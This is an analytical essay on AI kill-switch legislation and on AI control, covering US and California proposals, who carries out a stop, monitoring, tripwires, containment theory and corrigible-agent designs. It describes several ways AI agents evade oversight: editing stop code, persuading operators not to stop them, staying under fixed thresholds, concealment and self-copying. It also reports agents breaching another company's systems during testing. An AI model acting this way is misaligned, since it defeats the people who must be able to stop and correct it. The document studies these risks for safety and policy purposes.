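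Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, although a supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says it lets the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. Incidents include concealment and interference with a shutdown, so the department would not always have to wait for deaths or damage. But incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach that preceded the bill began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

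A company that violated the bill could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so the same penalty would be about 15% of its daily revenue and might cost less than obeying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

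The bill has no provision for testing the shutdown mechanism. Nor does it treat a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore first discover that its shutdown mechanism was broken when it tried to use it, then spend four weeks repairing it without violating the law. The department's rules might address this problem, but the bill doesn't require them to.

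By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress takes office on 3 January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but would let the company decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul thought the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act partly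 addresses this objection by setting thresholds for computing and revenue.

### California's order and what followed

California has gone further on testing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It asked a state agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. It also asked about placing such organisations inside the laboratories.

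The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that include mandatory outside oversight and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would step in when a company refused to contain its system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. An order would take effect at once, even if the company challenged it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passed.

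*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the United Arab Emirates newspaper Al Bayan, describes the technical part of the recommendations. Developers and their cloud providers would prepare shutdown procedures for training runs, autonomous agents and users' access. Independent organisations would test these procedures periodically, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the recommendations, models already running on outsiders' servers would be difficult to stop.

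None of this is law. California's legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organisations. Congress might also limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people more strongly.

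A government can also set conditions on the AI it buys. In September, Oregon's governor ordered the state to develop safeguards for buying AI and to consider requiring a kill switch for certain systems. Such requirements would apply only to what the state buys, but a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to accept them.

### Who carries out the stop?

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who carries out the stop | Who can change the rule | Status in early December 2026 |
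|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Revised in February |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, after hearing the evaluators | The developer | The developer, within any contract | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | The signatories | Signed, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person, through the system's stop function | EU lawmakers | Duties start in December 2027 |
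| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | The provider | EU lawmakers | Enforceable since August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | The developer | Congress, with details left to the department | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer | Congress | Fast-track request blocked |
| California's recommendations | The developer, then the state | The developer, with its cloud provider | State legislators | Not yet law |

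The developer or provider carries out the stop under almost every arrangement, even if a government decides on it. Every action listed in the AI Kill Switch Act is a command in the company's own software to refuse users' requests or halt the model's processes. If the company's AI agents maintain that software, a government order would take effect through code that the agents can edit. The order would then be only an advisory control on the agents, because the penalty of $20 million a day applies to the company and would not stop them.

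Article 14 has a similar weakness. It lets the provider build the oversight measures into the system itself and doesn't require the stop function to run on separate hardware or under a separate account. A stop button in the same program as the AI system could satisfy the wording but fail most of the tests that an emergency stop on a factory machine has to pass.

California's inclusion of cloud providers is a useful step, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer's machines without using the customer's software. An order could go directly to the provider as well as to the developer. Including providers helps less if the developer owns its data centres. Someone other than the developer would then have to control the breaker or hold the licence keys for the chips. Lawmakers could require a stop that works without the developer's software and let engineers choose the mechanism.

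### Influence on the person who decides

An AI system that can't reach the switch may still persuade somebody not to use it, as in Holtman's simulated car factory, where the AI system lobbied for delay. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more telling because it measures what people did, not only what they said they believed.

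The study makes it unwise to assume that an experienced person will see through a bad argument from a machine, but it doesn't show how often an AI system could talk a trained operator out of stopping it, or that a system would try to prevent a stop. Someone who hears an appeal for a charity has no duty to refuse it, whereas an operator may have written instructions, a colleague to consult, and warning that the system might argue. But operators may also come to trust a system they work with every day. Only an experiment with operators could settle which effect is stronger.

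An AI system is less likely to prevent a stop if any one operator can order it than if all operators must agree. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of talking any one operator out of a justified stop, and two operators are on duty. If both must agree, the system needs to persuade only one of them, and the chance that the stop fails is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If either can order it alone, the system has to persuade both, and the chance falls to 0.3² = 9%. Rocket launches use the second rule, and a "no-go" from any one station holds the launch. The same argument may work on both operators, though, so the true chance of failure is probably above 9%.

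Letting anyone stop the system also produces more mistaken stops. The company can mitigate this by letting one person halt the agent but requiring two to agree before it resumes. The company also has to protect the person who stops the agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's *andon cord*, which any worker can pull to halt the production line without punishment.

A company can also block the agent's messages to the people who decide whether to stop it, so that they judge its actions without hearing its reasons. They will sometimes misunderstand a harmless action and stop it, but this is usually acceptable when the action can wait. The restriction won't help if the agent's account of events reaches them through somebody else.

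### Relying on AI to know what happened

People who decide whether to stop an AI system rarely see its actions directly. They may read a summary written by the system, or by another copy of the same model working from the system's records. If the summary leaves out what matters, the system can influence their decision without having to persuade them. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that fluent output can conceal faulty reasoning.

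Suppose the agents write 200,000 log entries a day to a machine they can't edit, and a reviewer can read 2,000 of them, or 1%. Software outside the agents' reach picks those entries at random. If 500 of the day's entries record forbidden actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. The chance falls to 39% if there are 50, and to 1% if there is only one. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread misconduct but can't be relied on to catch a single disastrous action.

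An AI monitor is worth using because it can read every entry. To preserve independence, the company can have a different developer's model flag suspicious entries and let people check those entries and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives some idea of what the monitor misses. For the most serious decisions, people also need sources that no AI system wrote, such as the bank's balance or a phone call to a customer.

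### A stop fixed in advance

American stock exchanges avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance when trading will stop. When the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading halts for 15 minutes. It halts for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000, the three limits for the next day would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

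During a crash, nobody has to judge whether prices are justified, and a trader who is losing money can't argue for a few more minutes of trading. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the people who wrote the rule were calm when they wrote it. The exchanges use their own prices to measure the fall, and they control the systems that carry out trades. They can change the rule only with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market's regulator.

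The bank's €100,000 hold is a rule of the same type, as is an agreement that a cloud provider will cut off a group of agents if they contact more than a set number of unfamiliar machines in an hour. Like the radiation circuit added to the Therac-25, such rules work only for dangers that can be measured reliably, so they don't cover deception or a gradual loss of human understanding. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that fixed rules move discretion into defining and measuring the trigger.

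People who know the limit may also change their behaviour near it. China dropped its own trading halts within a week of introducing them in January 2016, because investors had rushed to sell before a halt stopped trading. An agent that knew about the bank's limit could keep each day's payments to €99,000. The damage would still be at most €99,000 a day, so the company should set the limit at a loss it can bear and use people or monitors to look for smaller problems.

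### Abuse, error and capture

A government could misuse a power to stop AI systems, just as it could misuse the licence keys for chips. It might use a supposed emergency to punish a company that had criticised it, or to shut down a model that journalists were using to examine leaked documents. Senator Kennedy wants to keep the kill switch away from every government. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies that own the models should control it. This would prevent abuse by governments, but it would leave the decision with a company that loses money whenever it stops its own model.

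Officials may find ways to stop AI systems even without a law written for the purpose. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. If so, a specific law with clear conditions could restrain the government as well as empower it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and report to Congress, and it would provide access to a federal court. But an order would stay in force while the department considered an objection. A company that used its full 48 hours to object might wait another five days for an answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown lasting a week could do a lot of harm to hospitals or businesses that relied on the model.

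Mistaken stops would probably be common, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an authority receives 200 alarms a year and two are genuine. If it recognises 95% of the genuine alarms and wrongly orders a stop for 5% of the others, it will stop about two dangerous systems and ten harmless ones. The power would still be useful, because a missed catastrophe may be irreversible while most stops can be undone. But the mistaken stops are a strong reason to begin with limited measures, such as suspending one account, and to make emergency orders expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.

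Better monitoring would help reduce these mistakes. FOX 13 Seattle reports that Bill Gates considers a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring of sophisticated models.

The opposite danger is that the authority becomes too close to the companies to use its power. This *capture* doesn't require bribery. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as saying that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will keep working with the auditors. California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself and revoke the licences of those that lack independence. NASA applies a demanding version of this principle, in which a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts.

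A supervisor can also be captured through its need for expertise, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to. A ban on hiring them would leave the supervisor unable to understand what it sees. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before a supervisor's staff can join a laboratory, but accept that some dependence will remain.

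A supervisor with legal independence and strong powers can still hesitate to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them. Reviewers could then see, before an emergency, that repeated warnings had led to no action.

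## Would external controls hold against a far more capable system?

Nobody can yet test external controls against a *superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that outdoes the best human minds in practically every field. Companies can test their controls only on current AI systems, so predictions about whether external controls would hold against a superintelligence rest mostly on argument. These predictions differ widely.

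### Capability and motivation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes *capability control*, which limits what a system can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it tries to do. External controls are a form of capability control, while corrigibility belongs to motivation selection. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists the four kinds of capability control in Bostrom's book. The last column of the table gives one way greater ability could weaken each.

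| Method | What people do | How a more capable system might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Cut the system off physically or limit what it can sense and send | It makes more of whatever channel remains |
| Incentives | Control a reward that the system depends on | It doubts that people will pay, or finds another source |
| Stunting | Give it slow hardware or poor data | It achieves more with the same resources |
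| Tripwires | Shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous | It recognises the trigger and stays below it |

Motivation selection includes programming ethical rules directly, teaching a system to stay within a limited role, and giving it a procedure for finding better moral rules than its designers have.

Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure, because the system may outgrow it and people will want to relax it. Sealing a computer in a metal room limits the harm it can do, but also its usefulness. If people manufacture a drug it designed, they have given it a way to act on the world. Bostrom argues that even limiting the system to a minimal communication channel can't fully guarantee safety.

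This argument is convincing for a control that stays the same while the system improves. If each new generation of systems had a 10% chance of defeating an unchanged control, the chance that at least one of seven generations would do so is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. But engineers can improve controls too, so the outcome depends on which side improves faster. Even a temporary control could be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to shape a system's motives.

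### An action space without a fixed edge

To be certain that a control is external, an engineer would have to know every action available to the system. This is easy in chess because the rules list the legal moves, and none of them lets a player damage the board. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that traditional models of rational action treat every agent this way, as cleanly separated from its environment. They study *embedded* agents, which are part of the world they act on and are made of parts that can be modified.

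An AI system is embedded in this sense. It draws current through the circuit breaker, heats the room, and shares a building and a staff with the controls meant to stop it. When designers draw a boundary around the system, they can account only for the connections they know about.

New knowledge can add actions without any change to the equipment. For example, programs on one processor can signal to each other through timing, which the seL4 proofs don't cover. This was always possible, but nobody could use it deliberately until someone thought of it. In Holtman's terms, the set of possible commands stays the same, but the system can put more of them to use. A system that knew far more than its engineers might have useful actions that they wouldn't think to block.

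However, an unknown action won't necessarily reach a particular control. Two centuries of discoveries about electricity haven't shown anyone how to run a computer without power. Engineers can also remove connections, which leaves fewer ways for an unknown action to reach a control. But they can't prove that no other actions exist by listing the known ones, so the claim that a control is external always rests on evidence, which may be strong or weak.

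### Limits that hold for any intelligence

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes basing controls on limits that intelligence can't change. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

Their proposal relies on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a written specification. Producing it takes four steps:

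1. Discover the knowledge and algorithms the software needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI systems would do most of this work, but people would keep control of the second step, with AI assistance. A simple program would then check the proof. This works even if the system that wrote the proof is untrustworthy and more intelligent than the checker, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 3,233, but anyone can quickly confirm that 53 × 61 works.

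Tegmark and Omohundro would put the checker in hardware that runs only code that has a valid proof. They compare this restriction to a law of physics for software on the chip. They would apply the same restriction to drones, laboratory machines and factories, starting with the most dangerous equipment. These would be terminal controls because they would not depend on the system's cooperation or its fear of punishment.

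The reasoning about proofs is sound, but a proof applies to a mathematical model of a chip, while the software runs on the physical chip. As with seL4, people have to check by other means that the chip matches the model. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That could happen, but a manufacturing defect or a channel missing from the model is a more immediate concern.

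The people around the hardware are even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But if an AI system persuades an employee to reveal a password, it can log in without violating that specification, and a proof that the computer meets the specification remains correct. They also mention that for 15 years, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have offered little protection, because the code was so easy to guess.

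Broad goals are also difficult to specify, unlike a limit of 20 deletions a day. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". If an advanced AI system helps write the specification, it may also influence which actions the specification forbids.

They expect that powerful systems with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so for now the approach suits the small programs around a model, such as permission checks and licence counters. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs since 2023, which should make these programs easier to verify, but verifying them wouldn't prove what the model itself will do.

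### Predicting harm and preventing it

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible even in principle. Their proof uses the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
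2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if *T* finishes, and otherwise it never gets that far.
4. Harm could therefore determine whether any *T* finishes on any *I*. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is valid, but its relevance depends on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system *containable* if a control blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A control that blocks everything doesn't have to make that prediction. Cutting the power stops harmful and harmless programs alike, and a counter can halt every program after a million steps without predicting what the program would have done next.

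A more useful control could sort programs into "safe", "harmful" and "don't know", and block the last two groups. The theorem implies that any such control that never lets a harmful program through must also block some harmless ones, which makes the system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but they think the restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This is a reason to expect pressure to relax a control, but it doesn't show that the control can't work.

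The theorem also requires that the system's programming language contain an operation that harms people. If nothing the program could do would cause harm, Harm could always return "no" and be correct. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out removing harmful actions from the action space, although this is hard to do completely for an embedded system.

It also doesn't rule out answers in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of *busy beavers*, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before they stop. The record program with five working states, discovered in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 other programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that none of them beats the 1989 program. People can sometimes settle particular cases of a question that no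 program can answer in general, but this case took 35 years, and the programs involved were vastly simpler than any AI system.

### Withholding power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate focuses too much on intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. A highly capable system without credentials, money or legal authority has little power, and people decide how much to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to grant that power over decades, and to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before they trust a system with important ones. In the meantime, they would rely on familiar layers of protection such as least privilege, monitoring, audits and circuit breakers.

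Under these conditions, each layer can be imperfect, because a system with little power has few ways to exploit a weakness, however intelligent it is. This argument depends on capability turning into power no faster than careful institutions allow.

People might grant power faster than that. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* says that a United Nations panel found in July that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, if a company reviewed its agents' permissions once a year, the agents would be able to handle tasks three to eight times as complex as at the previous review. Pressure from competitors might lead the company to expand the permissions just as quickly.

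A system might also take power that nobody gave it. In July, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The model had not been released, so being cautious about adopting AI gave hospitals and banks no protection from it.

The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. Its immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel as saying that several layers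 of protection failed at once.

The panel is right not to draw assurance from one contained incident, because controls that contain one system may not contain a more capable one. But the incident doesn't show that a more capable system would defeat well-built controls, because these controls had ordinary gaps. In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

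### Overseers who can't judge what they oversee

People who withhold power from a system have to judge how much it should have. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that those who hold authority and those who check them have roughly comparable minds. Rost analyses a hypothetical superintelligence with limited authority over people, but the argument also matters for people who supervise AI systems, since they too have to assess something that may understand more than they do.

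Rost divides accountability into three parts. *Transparency* lets overseers see what an institution does and why, *answerability* requires it to justify its decisions, and *sanctionability* lets someone impose consequences. For a central bank, one part can be weak while the others still work. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can question its governor and the government can appoint a new one. The legislators don't have to be better economists than the governor, because they can see whether inflation is on target.

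If a system far exceeds its overseers, Rost expects all three parts to weaken together, because each requires the overseers to evaluate its performance. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Public targets might not solve the problem, since the system could influence the measurements and might be the only one able to tell whether the measurements still reflected what people cared about.

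Rost distinguishes *opaque* reasoning, which better research tools might reveal, from *incomprehensible* reasoning, which people can't understand even when they can see all of it. Nobody knows yet which kind advanced AI will have, but if its reasoning is only opaque, part of the problem becomes an engineering task.

The argument applies more strongly to decisions than to enforcement. A bank can hold a €5 million payment without understanding why the billing agent wants to send it. But if the agent gives reasons for an exception, the managers who can release the payment have to assess them. AI systems can already out-persuade experts, so the agent's reasons may convince the managers even if they are bad. A fixed limit may therefore keep working after its owners no longer understand the system, but they may be unable to judge requests to raise it. Rost describes how legislatures might hand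 an AI system one responsibility after another because it had performed well, with each step lawful and democratically approved.

### A corrigible agent on paper

If people can't reliably judge a system's actions or limit its abilities forever, its motives matter more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that meets the five conditions Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button.

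Nayebi first proves that an ordinary reward function can't meet all five in every setting where an agent can tamper with its own reward and where some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still earn it something. The proposed agent instead has five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward it for:

1. waiting for human approval before it acts,
2. leaving the off switch as usable as it would be if the agent did nothing,
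3. telling the truth,
4. avoiding irreversible side effects,
5. doing its task.

The agent adds up these utilities, using weights far enough apart to preserve their order. Suppose the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. If the agent acts without approval, its first utility falls from +1 to −1, and it loses 200 points. It could gain at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 points from the last three utilities, so it waits for approval.

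Small side effects are harder to rule out. Side effects range in size from 0 to 1, and the agent loses up to 50 points for them, but it can gain 20 points from the task. An effect smaller than 0.4 might therefore still leave the agent with a net gain. Nayebi suggests rounding small effects up to a minimum size.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for this agent is to wait, keep the switch working and tell the truth. Corrigibility alone doesn't make the agent beneficial, which also requires Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. Vigilance means that the human stops the agent whenever stopping is better, a demanding assumption when the agent asks permission for every action. If 1,000 agents asked for approval 100 times a second, no human staff could consider each request.

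The guarantee for many rounds allows for small errors in what the agent has learned, but it applies only to very short-sighted agents. Let γ be the value that the agent places on a reward one round ahead, compared with the same reward now. Nayebi requires three safety margins to exceed

2*M*γ/(1 − γ),

where *M* is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted value of the task. The third margin is smaller than the fourth weight, while *M* is more than four times that weight, because the first three weights are all larger. So γ/(1 − γ) has to be below 1/8, which means that γ has to be below 1/9.

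An agent that discounts the next round this heavily already has little reason to resist shutdown. The bound on its chance of failure also multiplies any error by a factor that grows more than ninefold with each added round. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about systems that plan far ahead, which would be the hardest to contain.

Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the agent's values. An argument similar to Alfonseca and colleagues' shows that no program can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi instead proposes checking behaviour over a fixed number of steps, which is feasible but can't rule out a later violation.

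External controls can help because detecting a change to an agent is much easier than predicting what the changed agent will do. A separate processor can compare the agent's weights with an approved copy that the agent can't edit. The operator can also restart the agent from that copy before it runs for more steps than anyone has checked. The comparison doesn't detect changes in behaviour that come from new instructions or the agent's stored notes.

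The 2025 version calls the framework "implementable". In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi says the results don't provide a turn-key solution for current language models. Developers would still have to find ways to train the five utilities accurately.

### Do external controls and corrigibility need each other?

External controls can largely replace corrigibility for a limited system such as Holtman's self-driving car. For a system with broad abilities and connections, external controls and corrigibility each make up for weaknesses in the other.

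An external control used alone gives the system an incentive to look for ways around it, as binding stop requests did in Hudson's game. A corrigible system wouldn't have that incentive and would also report broken safeguards, which would help engineers who can't list every action the system could take.

Corrigibility alone leaves people unprotected if training fails or someone alters the system. They also cannot reliably confirm that a system is corrigible, since it may behave well during a test for other reasons. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate gave full authority for at most six months in an emergency. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in 16 days and immediately resigned. His willingness to leave mattered, but so did the term limit and other Romans' ability to enforce consequences if he stayed.

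Combining corrigibility with external controls reduces the risk less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose 1% of systems aren't corrigible and external controls fail 1% of the time in ordinary tests. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail in one case in 10,000. But a system that isn't corrigible may search for gaps in the controls. If it finds a gap half the time, both fail in one case in 200.

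Rost considers how a system far more capable than its overseers might remain correctable. It might value the constraints for their own sake, or conclude that keeping people's trust served its purposes, or its architecture might make the constraints impossible to escape. Nobody has shown how to achieve any of these at that level of capability. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, calls for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. If developers can't provide that assurance for a new system, they can decline to run it without having to predict what it would do.
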